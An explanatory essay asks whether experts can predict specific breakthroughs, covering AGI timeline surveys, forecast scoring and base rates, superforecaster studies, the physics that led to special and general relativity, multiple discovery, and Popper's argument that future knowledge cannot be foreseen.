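# Can experts predict a specific scientific or technological breakthrough before it happens?

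## What it means to predict a discovery

Forecasting in science and technology means trying to say which discoveries and inventions will come, what they will consist of and when they will arrive. Governments rely on it to choose research to fund, and companies rely on it to plan products that nobody can build yet. For decades, meteorologists have studied weather forecasts and psychologists have studied political forecasts. Forecasts of breakthroughs are harder to study, partly because breakthroughs are rare and partly because people often cannot describe one until it has happened.

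Could a well-informed physicist in 1900 have predicted relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of space and time? If not, that might be a reason to discount an expert who now says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, is five or fifty years away. It might also be no reason, because the two predictions may differ in kind.

Experts do predict specific breakthroughs, but their predictions differ. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years off. By October 2026 he had cut that to two or three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). The AI experts surveyed in spring 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median year of 2050.

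Some of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. In the survey, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

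### Four kinds of statement

A forecast of content states in advance what will be discovered. "Relativity is coming", said in 1900, could have been such a forecast if it meant, for example, that two observers in relative motion will disagree about whether two events happened at the same moment. Anyone who could have said that and given good reasons for it would already have had a large part of the theory.

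A forecast of a named goal requires much less, because it states only that people will achieve something they can already describe, usually by a certain date. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which Herbert Simon had delivered as a talk to operations researchers in November 1957, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The audience could understand that prediction without knowing how the winning program would work.

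A trend forecast is a prediction that a measured quantity will keep changing at a given rate. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, gives an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland expected the share to double each year, which would bring it to 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Trend forecasts can work well over short periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close on four of five AI tests and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth.

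Other predictions are claims of impossibility, which state that something will never happen, or will not happen within some period. The nineteenth-century physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond claimed that people would never know the nature of matter or of consciousness. *Climbing the Critical Line* recounts how the mathematician David Hilbert attacked this doctrine in a famous 1930 speech.

Around 1920, Hilbert predicted in a lecture in Göttingen when three unsolved problems would be solved, according to Cosgrave's *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*, which draws on Constance Reid's biography. He was hopeful that he would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought the youngest people present might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved. But he said nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2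 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

Hilbert's predicted order was backwards. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, and Carl Siegel, who had attended the lecture, had found one too. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, when the youngest listeners would have been over ninety. Hilbert died in 1943 without seeing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved.

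Few people alive in 1920 knew more about these problems than Hilbert did. Three remarks in a lecture are a small sample, and he may not have weighed them carefully. Still, his mistake is easy to understand. He knew how far the existing methods were from each result but could not foresee the method that Aleksandr Gelfond would publish in 1929, on which Siegel built his proof.

This is also why success at one kind of statement does not carry over to another. A trend forecast needs a run of past measurements. A forecast of a named goal needs some idea of how often people reach goals of that sort. A claim that something is impossible needs an argument that covers every method, including those nobody has thought of. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, a reader replying in the same journal advised forecasters to "never make negative predictions."

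### Whether, when and by what route

A forecast that a named goal will be reached can be right about whether it will happen but wrong about when or how. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but wrong about when. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* notes that the strongest programs of 1968 played below master level and that the win came with IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. They were at best half right about the method, since they put their hopes in programs that used human-like rules of thumb, while Deep Blue relied heavily on special chips that searched some 200 million positions a second. Hilbert was right that Fermat's problem would need entirely new methods, but he wrongly expected it to be solved after the Riemann hypothesis.

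People often confuse whether a discovery will happen with when it will happen, and the AGI survey shows why the difference matters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of its coming by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% puts the overall chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though these figures are rough because they combine group medians. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore overstates the experts' confidence in both the event and the date. Two experts who answer "five years" and "fifty years" could even be basing their answers on the same distribution.

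### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau this way. When the forecasters gave rain at least an 80% chance, it rained half the time.

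Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and never helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Brier wanted a score that would also reward telling the days apart, and that a forecaster could not improve by stating something other than an honest belief. What people now call the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaged over many questions, it runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. (Brier's own version added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

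The score rewards honesty for a simple reason. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states f, the score to expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated forecast f, and it is zero when f equals p. Stating a number above or below p therefore makes the expected score worse. In Brier's ten-day example, a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored about 0.1.

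Suppose two people forecast a breakthrough, one giving it a 2% chance and the other 20%. If it happens, the first scores (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96 and the second (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64. Both scores are bad, but the first is much worse. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.04, a difference of only about 0.04. Over many similar questions, the 2% forecaster scores better as long as fewer than 11% of the events occur.

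One outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Someone who gives 2% to each of fifty events should expect one of them to happen, and that forecast will seem wrong even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The event is some evidence that 2% was too low, since it was ten times as likely if the right figure was 20%, but it is weak evidence about the forecaster. Comparing forecasters closely can take more events than there are scientific revolutions to test them on. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 questions about past events, which AI systems answered from a frozen archive of documents, to detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004.

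Many forecasts cannot be compared this way because nobody can tell what probability the forecaster meant. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean far lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the forecast scores anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, depending on whose interpretation is used.

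Dismissals can be just as unclear. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once likened worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and a commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* remarked that things would look very different if people knew such language meant a 10% chance. Leaving out the date also makes a prediction hard to test, because waiting can never disprove "it will happen one day" or confirm "it will never happen."

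### Base rates and the wording of the question

Forecasters who give numbers usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. To find one, they must choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. For breakthroughs, this choice can affect the forecast more than any later step.

Mayland's second forecast for the Forecasting Research Institute was about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. At the time of the forecast, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Counting from 2000, that is one solution in about 175 problem-years (seven problems times 25 years). But Mayland objected that the problems predate 2000 and had been open for something like a century on average,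 which makes it one solution in about 700 problem-years. Without taking AI into account, the first count suggests a chance of about 17% that one of the six remaining problems will be solved within five years, and the second suggests about 4%.

Mayland settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, mainly because Hassabis had suggested in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. The panel's experts and skilled forecasters each had a median of about 20% for 2030. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because he took "solved" to mean recognised by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. A proof published during 2026 therefore could not count by the end of 2027, so the 2% was not an estimate of what AI could do by then.

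### Knowing a subject and forecasting it

Hilbert's lecture suggests that knowing a field and forecasting it may be separate skills. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues entered in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011. Between 2,200 and 3,900 volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, and the organisers worded each question so that nobody could dispute the outcome. The most accurate 2% became known as superforecasters. The volunteers included a filmmaker and a retired pipe installer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. The best of them scored high on intelligence tests and were more willing than others to change their minds. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy.

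The same article repeats a well-known claim that superforecasters were almost 30% more accurate than career intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) checked the original study and found that the 30% figure was for the project's best statistical method for pooling forecasts, which drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The review found little good evidence in the other available studies that skilled generalists beat subject experts.

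A later tournament, held in 2022, compared the two groups more directly by asking 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, weapons and disease. For the 38 questions that have since resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering in their own fields. Both groups did far better than the educated public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

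Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped the experts, though not nearly enough. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was also unrelated to their beliefs about risks by 2100, so we can't use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The original tournament is little more help with long-range forecasts because, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out, its questions looked only months to a year ahead.

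Another approach is to combine many people's judgements. One way is to take the median forecast, which in the 2022 tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual's. Another is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. technicalities and colleagues found that well-designed pools beat markets with few traders. Market prices are still hard to improve on. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench, an ongoing test that gives forecasters the market price along with the question, and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. A prediction market still needs a question that somebody can write down and settle.

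People disagree about how far scientific discoveries can be predicted. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, even in principle. Tetlock and other forecasting researchers hold that people can make sound estimates of an achievement's probability once they can name it. Those who track progress in computing and AI, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the research group Epoch AI, use measured trends to estimate when such an achievement will arrive.

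## What physicists foresaw before relativity

Einstein published two theories of relativity. Special relativity (1905) is about space, time and steady motion, and general relativity (1915) extends it to gravity. In the years before 1905, leading physicists gave lectures on the state and future of their subject, so we can compare what they expected with what happened. Several people were close to special relativity by 1904, but nobody, including Einstein, was close to general relativity in 1910.

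### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

In July 1894 Albert Michelson, an American physicist famous for his measurements of light, gave an address at the University of Chicago. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he first warned that it is never safe to rule out future marvels. He then called it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established" and that progress would come chiefly from applying them. People often quote him as saying, less cautiously, that physics was finished.

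By 1903 Albert Michelson had dropped most of his caution. In his book *Light Waves and Their Uses* he wrote that physicists had already found all the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries ever displacing them was exceedingly remote. This was nearly a claim of impossibility, and Einstein's special relativity contradicted it two years later.

He had better grounds for expecting most future discoveries to come from finer measurement, in "the sixth place of decimals", a phrase he had borrowed from another physicist. One of his examples was Neptune, which Urbain Le Verrier had located from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus. He also extrapolated from the growing need for precision. Two thousand years earlier nobody had needed a division smaller than an inch, and two hundred years earlier only the most careful workmen had needed to measure anything finer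 than a sixteenth of an inch. By 1894 an error of a thousandth of an inch could ruin an engine.

Precision did keep improving, and physicists used it to find exceptions to the known laws. Michelson was wrong to think these exceptions would only lead to additional laws and leave the old ones standing. His own 1887 result was one of the most troubling exceptions.

### An ether nobody could detect

Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light is a wave and assumed that it must travel through a medium, as sound travels through air. They called this medium the ether and supposed that it filled all space. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it should be moving through the ether, and light should seem to travel at slightly different speeds in different directions.

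The effect is tiny. Suppose that light goes to a mirror at distance L and back, while the whole apparatus moves through the ether at speed v. If the mirror lies straight ahead, the light closes on it at c − v, where c is the speed of light in the ether, and returns at c + v. The round trip takes

(2L/c) × 1/(1 − v²/c²).

If the mirror is off to the side, the light follows a slanting path and the round trip takes

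(2L/c) × 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

The difference is about (L/c)(v²/c²), and for the Earth v²/c² is one hundred-millionth. According to *Henri Poincare's St. Louis lecture* (Kobzarev, 1974), James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe electricity, magnetism and light, thought shortly before his death in 1879 that nobody could detect anything so small. Michelson first tried to detect it in 1881.

Michelson split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles and brought them back together, which produced a pattern of light and dark fringes. If the ether delayed one half more than the other, the fringes would shift as the instrument turned. His first attempt was barely sensitive enough to detect this. In 1887 he repeated it with the chemist Edward Morley on a larger instrument. Giacomini (2025) explains in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*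 that the expected shift was now several tenths of a fringe, which they could easily have seen. They found no such shift. Kobzarev puts the upper limit on any shift at between a twentieth and a fortieth of the expected effect.

George FitzGerald in Dublin and Hendrik Lorentz in Leiden independently suggested that motion through the ether shortens every object by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²) along its direction of travel, which would make the two round trips take equal times. The Earth's diameter would shrink by one part in 200 million, or about six centimetres. Lorentz reasoned that motion should squeeze a solid by that amount if the forces that hold it together behave like electrical forces, though nobody had shown that they do.

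### Kelvin's two clouds

In April 1900 Lord Kelvin, one of Britain's most famous physicists, lectured in London on two "clouds" over the theory that heat and light are forms of motion. The published version, *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (Kelvin, 1901), treats the ether as an elastic solid and gives as the first cloud the question of how the Earth could move through it. Kelvin proposed that ether and matter can occupy the same space, so the Earth need not push the ether aside. This would have satisfied him, but it conflicted with Michelson and Morley's experiment, in which he could find no flaw. He thought the idea that objects contract as they move through the ether was brilliant, but he still judged the cloud "very dense".

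The other cloud was the equipartition theorem, a rule for how energy divides among the ways molecules can move. It gave wrong values for the heat needed to warm some substances, and Kelvin suspected physicists would have to abandon it.

Special relativity later solved the first problem Kelvin had identified, which concerned the ether, and quantum mechanics solved the second. He had picked out two of the right problems but foresaw neither solution. He wanted to solve the ether problem with a better theory of the ether, but physicists solved it with a theory that didn't need one.

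Later writers have misreported what Kelvin said. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, checked thirteen accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular books and found mistakes in all of them. Twelve identified the second cloud as the problem of black-body radiation, where textbooks usually begin the story of quantum theory, but Kelvin never mentioned it. Some writers wrongly say he called the clouds "small". Others credit him with saying there was nothing new to discover in physics, a statement that appears nowhere in his writings. These errors make Kelvin seem both more complacent and more prophetic than he was. Anyone using famous predictions as evidence needs to check the original wording.

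### Poincaré in St. Louis

The French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré came much closer. In September 1904 he spoke at a congress held alongside the world's fair in St. Louis, and asked whether physics would look much the same in ten years or go through a profound transformation. Poincaré (1905), in *The Principles of Mathematical Physics*, the earlier of two English translations, declined to prophesy. The most eminent scientists of 1804, he said, would have talked nonsense about the science of the coming century. They would have thought their predictions bold, and the predictions would have turned out timid. As for himself, if he had known what somebody would discover tomorrow, "I would long ago have published it to secure me the priority." (Karl Popper later developed the same thought into a general argument.)

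*The Present and the Future of Mathematical Physics*, the other translation (Poincaré, 1906), includes the refusal and the comparison with 1804 but not the joke. It also has extra remarks about radium, so the two translators may have worked from slightly different texts.

Poincaré described the current state of physics rather than predicting its future, and he saw symptoms of a serious crisis. Physicists had once tried to explain everything by forces between particles. When that stopped working, they came to rely on a few general principles, such as the conservation of energy and of mass. One of these was the principle of relativity, according to which the laws of physics must be the same for an observer at rest and one moving steadily in a straight line, so that neither can tell which of them is moving.

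He then went through the evidence against almost every principle on his list. Radium gave off heat with no obvious source. Specks in a liquid never stopped jiggling, as if heat were turning back into motion without any other change. A lighthouse should recoil from its own beam, but no other object feels the opposite push until the beam hits something. Very fast electrons seemed to get heavier as they sped up.

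The ether threatened the principle of relativity because it ought to provide a standard of rest. Poincaré described what Lorentz had needed to assume to save the principle, beginning with clocks. Two observers, A and B, set their watches by exchanging light signals and allowing for the time the light takes. If both are moving through the ether with B in front, light takes longer to go from A to B than from B to A, because B is moving away from the light and A is moving toward it. The observers don't know this, so they assume equal travel times and set their watches wrongly. They can never notice, because everything at A is late by the same amount. Lorentz called the reading of such a watch "local time". If all bodies also contract, and all forces and masses change to match, the motion becomes undetectable. Poincaré admired the ingenuity but complained that Lorentz had succeeded only by piling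 up hypotheses.

Poincaré said that if the results held up, physicists might have to build an entirely new mechanics, in which a body would resist acceleration more and more as it sped up and nothing could pass the speed of light. The old mechanics would remain a good approximation at ordinary speeds. All of this is true in special relativity, and Einstein submitted his paper on it nine months later.

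Poincaré still fell well short of forecasting relativity. He introduced the new mechanics with a "perhaps", and he ended by saying that nothing yet ruled out the old principles surviving intact. He also described other possibilities. The laws of physics might become statistical, as they later did in quantum mechanics. Or matter moving through the ether might alter it, so that light travelled faster in some directions than in others, which turned out to be wrong. He advised modifying Lorentz's theory little by little.

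In 1904, Poincaré expected the regular pattern of colours in the light from glowing gases to hold great surprises. He was right, since work on that problem led to quantum mechanics, but he also hoped that solving it would help to rescue the principles of physics. Kobzarev points out that nobody at the time could tell that physics had several largely separate problems. Poincaré was optimistic because physics had already come through one crisis with much of its knowledge intact, which gave him only a single case to generalise from.

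Poincaré did commit himself on one question. Michelson had failed to detect the Earth's absolute motion, and some people hoped that astronomers would succeed by measuring the positions of stars to a thousandth of an arcsecond. Poincaré said that they would fail too, however precise they became, and that theorists should plan for it. Like Michelson in 1903, he was claiming that something was impossible, but his claim has lasted. He was ruling out one kind of observation after a long series of failed attempts to make it, whereas Michelson was ruling out the replacement of the known laws by ideas that nobody had yet had, about which he couldn't have had evidence.

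Poincaré made one of his best predictions much earlier, in lectures he published with an introduction dated 1888. He wrote that physicists would no doubt one day reject the ether as useless (Weinstein, 2012, *Poincaré's Dynamics of the Electron*). He didn't say when, and he kept the ether himself when he had the chance to reject it in 1905.

### What Einstein added

In May 1905 Poincaré was sending Lorentz corrections to Lorentz's equations. At about the same time Einstein, who worked at the patent office in Bern, told his friend Conrad Habicht that he had a rough draft on the electrodynamics of moving bodies. Poincaré's summary went to the French Academy of Sciences on 5 June, and Einstein's paper reached the journal *Annalen der Physik* on 30 June. Both men had the same equations for converting the position x and time t that one observer measures into those of another who moves past at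 speed v:

x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

If two events happen at the same time t but a distance d apart along the direction of motion, the second equation gives values of t′ that differ by γvd/c². The events are therefore simultaneous for one observer but not for the other.

Poincaré and Einstein could both do this subtraction, but they interpreted it differently. Poincaré took t as the real time, belonging to someone at rest in the ether, and t′ as the apparent time on a moving observer's watch. Einstein assumed the principle of relativity and that the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source, then worked out what clocks and rulers must show. He dropped the distinction between real and apparent time because the times of all steadily moving observers were equally valid, and his theory did not need the ether.

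Lorentz and Poincaré had to show that every force in nature changes in exactly the way needed to make the motion undetectable, and, as Kobzarev explains, this led them into questions about the structure of the electron that nobody could answer. Einstein avoided those questions. He soon derived E = mc², though as late as 1934 he saw no sign that anyone would obtain energy from the atom. MathPages' *Who Invented Relativity?* quotes him late in life describing the new step as seeing that the equations were about "the nature of space and time in general" and went beyond Maxwell's theory.

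Historians disagree about how large a step special relativity was. Weinstein argues that Poincaré did not have a theory of relativity in Einstein's sense, because he kept the ether and never treated the two observers as interchangeable. Giacomini places the real revolution earlier, in Maxwell's equations, which imply a universal speed of light, and regards special relativity as their necessary consequence. Even if Giacomini is right, this is weak evidence that relativity was predictable, because physicists took about forty years to see what the equations implied after Maxwell gave them their final form in 1864.

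Poincaré came close again in the long version of his paper, which he submitted in July 1905, before Einstein's had appeared. He described the kind of solution that was needed but did not find it. He was puzzled that the speed of light appeared in the laws of every force, and he compared the situation to astronomy before Copernicus. The planets' motions had shared a common period for no apparent reason, until Copernicus changed the point of view and the coincidence disappeared. Poincaré wrote that the speed of light might appear everywhere because of how people make measurements, and that changing how they measure might destroy Lorentz's theory altogether.

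It is hard to say how independently Poincaré and Einstein worked. Giacomini (2026), in *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904*, shows that the lecture appeared in a Paris review in November 1904, a mathematical journal in December, *The Monist* in January 1905 and then a book, all before Einstein submitted his paper. Mathematicians in Göttingen discussed it that January. This doesn't prove that Einstein read the lecture, although he had read an earlier book in which Poincaré questioned absolute time. In a 1955 letter to his biographer Carl Seelig, quoted in matt-attack's online discussion *Without Einstein, would General Relativity be discovered by now?*, Einstein said that in 1905 he had known only Lorentz's work of 1895. Martinez (2009), in *Discovery and Invention*, notes that almost no documents from the time show how Einstein arrived at his ideas.

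### Mercury, Vulcan and general relativity

In St. Louis, Poincaré had asked what would become of Newton's law of gravity if mass was not constant, but he did not pursue the question. Special relativity made the problem worse, because in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, which is impossible if nothing travels faster than light. Physicists after 1905 therefore had good reason to expect a new theory of gravity. They also had an old observation that Newton's theory did not explain.

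Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly swings round the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier added up the effects of the other planets and found that the orbit was turning 38 arcseconds per century faster than they could explain. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the excess over a century is about a fortieth of the apparent width of the Moon. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is less than a ten-millionth of its total motion, too small to show up in Michelson's sixth decimal place.

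Le Verrier had solved a similar problem in 1846, when he explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by an unseen planet. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position on the first night they looked. He now proposed one or more small planets inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses for decades. Two Americans thought they had seen it in 1878, but nobody could confirm it, and eclipse photographs taken up to 1908 showed nothing. Others suggested a cloud of dust near the Sun, or changed the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016.

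Le Verrier twice inferred an unseen planet from unexplained orbital motion, correctly with Neptune and incorrectly with Vulcan. Such motion shows that something is missing from the calculation, but it may be an object or a better law. In 1859 the best precedent was Neptune, so a sensible forecaster would have expected Vulcan to exist.

Einstein took on the problem in 1907, the year he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, which implied that gravity and acceleration are closely related. That December, eight years before he had the theory, he told Habicht that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit with a relativistic theory of gravity. From 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with the geometry of curved spaces, and in 1913 they published a theory with the wrong equations. Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated that it accounted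 for only 18 arcseconds of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

On 18 November 1915, with the equations almost in their final form, Einstein got the right answer. The extra turn in each orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, a the orbit's average radius (half its long axis) and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits make 43. Einstein had no spare number to adjust to make it fit.

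Einstein had competitors. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published theories of gravity in 1912 and 1913 that were compatible with special relativity and much simpler than Einstein's. In Nordström's theory, however, gravity does not bend light, and Mercury's orbit turns slightly in the wrong direction. David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, began working on the equations himself, and submitted a paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final version. Historians still argue about whether that paper already contained the correct equations, because the surviving proofs are incomplete and differ from what Hilbert printed in 1916.

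The American Institute of Physics exhibit *Einstein* describes both Poincaré and Hilbert as "on the trail of relativity", but only Poincaré started before Einstein, and he had been working on the problem for ten years. Hilbert joined the search for the equations of general relativity in its last few months and adopted Einstein's central idea, that gravity is a matter of the geometry of space and time. Without Einstein's work, Hilbert would probably not have been looking for those equations in 1915.

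### Do discoveries come when their time is ripe?

In his letter to Seelig, Einstein wrote that special relativity, in retrospect, "was ripe for discovery in 1905". People also report him as saying that nobody else would soon have found the general theory, but that remark seems to circulate only at second hand, so it is weak evidence. Guesses about how much longer general relativity would have taken without him range from a few years to three centuries. In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Feynman and other physicists derived his equations another way, starting from a hypothetical particle that carries gravity, but they already knew which equations they were trying to reach.

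If discoveries happen once the earlier work they depend on is done, experts might be able to forecast them by recognising when that point is reached. The usual evidence for this view of discovery is that two or more people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which is called multiple discovery. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the elements an invention needs, someone will combine them, because there are always enough able people.

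In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries, meaning discoveries that two or more scientists made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more. Kelvin alone took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. Merton thought that discoveries credited to one person would often have been multiples too, if other scientists hadn't dropped their projects when they learned that somebody else had finished. On this view, great scientists matter mainly because they make many discoveries sooner than others would have.

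Such lists include only discoveries that people made, so a discovery that was possible in 1850 but that nobody made for a century does not count against the theory. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, illustrated the problem in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three, a ratio of 3 to 1. The ratio of double to triple discoveries in Merton's collection is 3.5 to 1. But 368 of the apples, more than a third, will have no hand on them. A record full of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with many missed ones.

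Scientists read the same journals and work on the same problems, which makes some discoveries far more likely than others. Special relativity is a good example. Three people had most of the equations by mid-1905, and Einstein and Poincaré submitted their versions within a month of each other. General relativity fits this pattern poorly, because the other theorists working on gravity either took a different approach or followed Einstein.

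Even for special relativity, though, it was much easier to see afterwards that physics had been ready for the discovery. Poincaré knew the problem as well as anyone at the time, but less than a year before it was solved, he thought that patching Lorentz's theory might be enough. So a discovery can be nearly inevitable even when nobody can predict what it will be.

### What a forecaster could have said in 1904 and 1910

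A well-informed forecaster in 1904 could have identified the goal of finding a single theory to explain why nobody could detect motion through the ether. The puzzle had been open for 17 years. Knowing only that, and with no reason to think the puzzle was near its beginning or its end, the forecaster could have used a simple rule to estimate the chance of a solution within ten more years as 10/(17 + 10), or 37%. Anyone who had followed Lorentz's progress should have given a higher estimate. Some of the theory's content could also have been predicted, as Poincaré showed with his limit at the speed of light, because it followed from equations that Lorentz had already published, but the new idea about time could not have been predicted in the same way.

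In 1910 a forecaster could again have named the goal: a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and, with luck, explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But the anomaly had puzzled astronomers for 51 years, and the same rule gives only a 16% chance of a solution by 1920. Einstein's interest in the problem would have justified a higher estimate, though nobody could have said how much higher. In either year, a forecaster could safely have extended Michelson's trend in precision, but could not have used it to predict what the better instruments would show.

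Physicists could not have predicted the content of general relativity in 1910, although most of the ingredients existed. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and everything else Einstein started from was in print by 1911, the cut-off date in the test that Hassabis proposes for AI. But nobody had a reason to connect Riemann's geometry with gravity, and Einstein himself began to learn the subject only in 1912.

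## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Nobody in 1910 foresaw the content of general relativity. Physicists may have lacked imagination, or the theory may have been impossible to foresee. Karl Popper thought that predicting such a discovery was logically impossible.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked political theories based on what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its next stages. Marx, for example, thought that capitalism would have to give way to socialism. Popper's case against all such theories depended on a claim about science.

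### Popper's five steps

Popper condensed the argument into five steps in his preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. In plainer words they are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
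4. So there can be no theory of history that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something that cannot be done.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with the example of Thomas Malthus. Malthus predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite, but he couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land.

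The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the growth of scientific knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Poincaré had made the same point as a joke in St. Louis. But Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a logical proof.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* uses an example to explain the gap in Popper's argument. A professor tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, if people will learn something only tomorrow, they don't know it today, but that doesn't show which discoveries, if any, are out of reach today. The article accepts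 that the future will bring many surprises, as the past did, but it treats this as a reasonable inference from experience rather than the logical conclusion Popper had promised.

The step from science to history is also weaker than it looks, because some historical developments might not depend on new knowledge, even if nobody can predict all of science. A Marxist could say that the fall of capitalism is one of them. A follower of Popper can answer that new knowledge might rescue capitalism. In McDonough's example, capitalists could read Marx, learn what was wrong with their system and change it in time to prevent a revolution. Popper himself claimed only that people cannot predict events to the extent that new knowledge may affect them.

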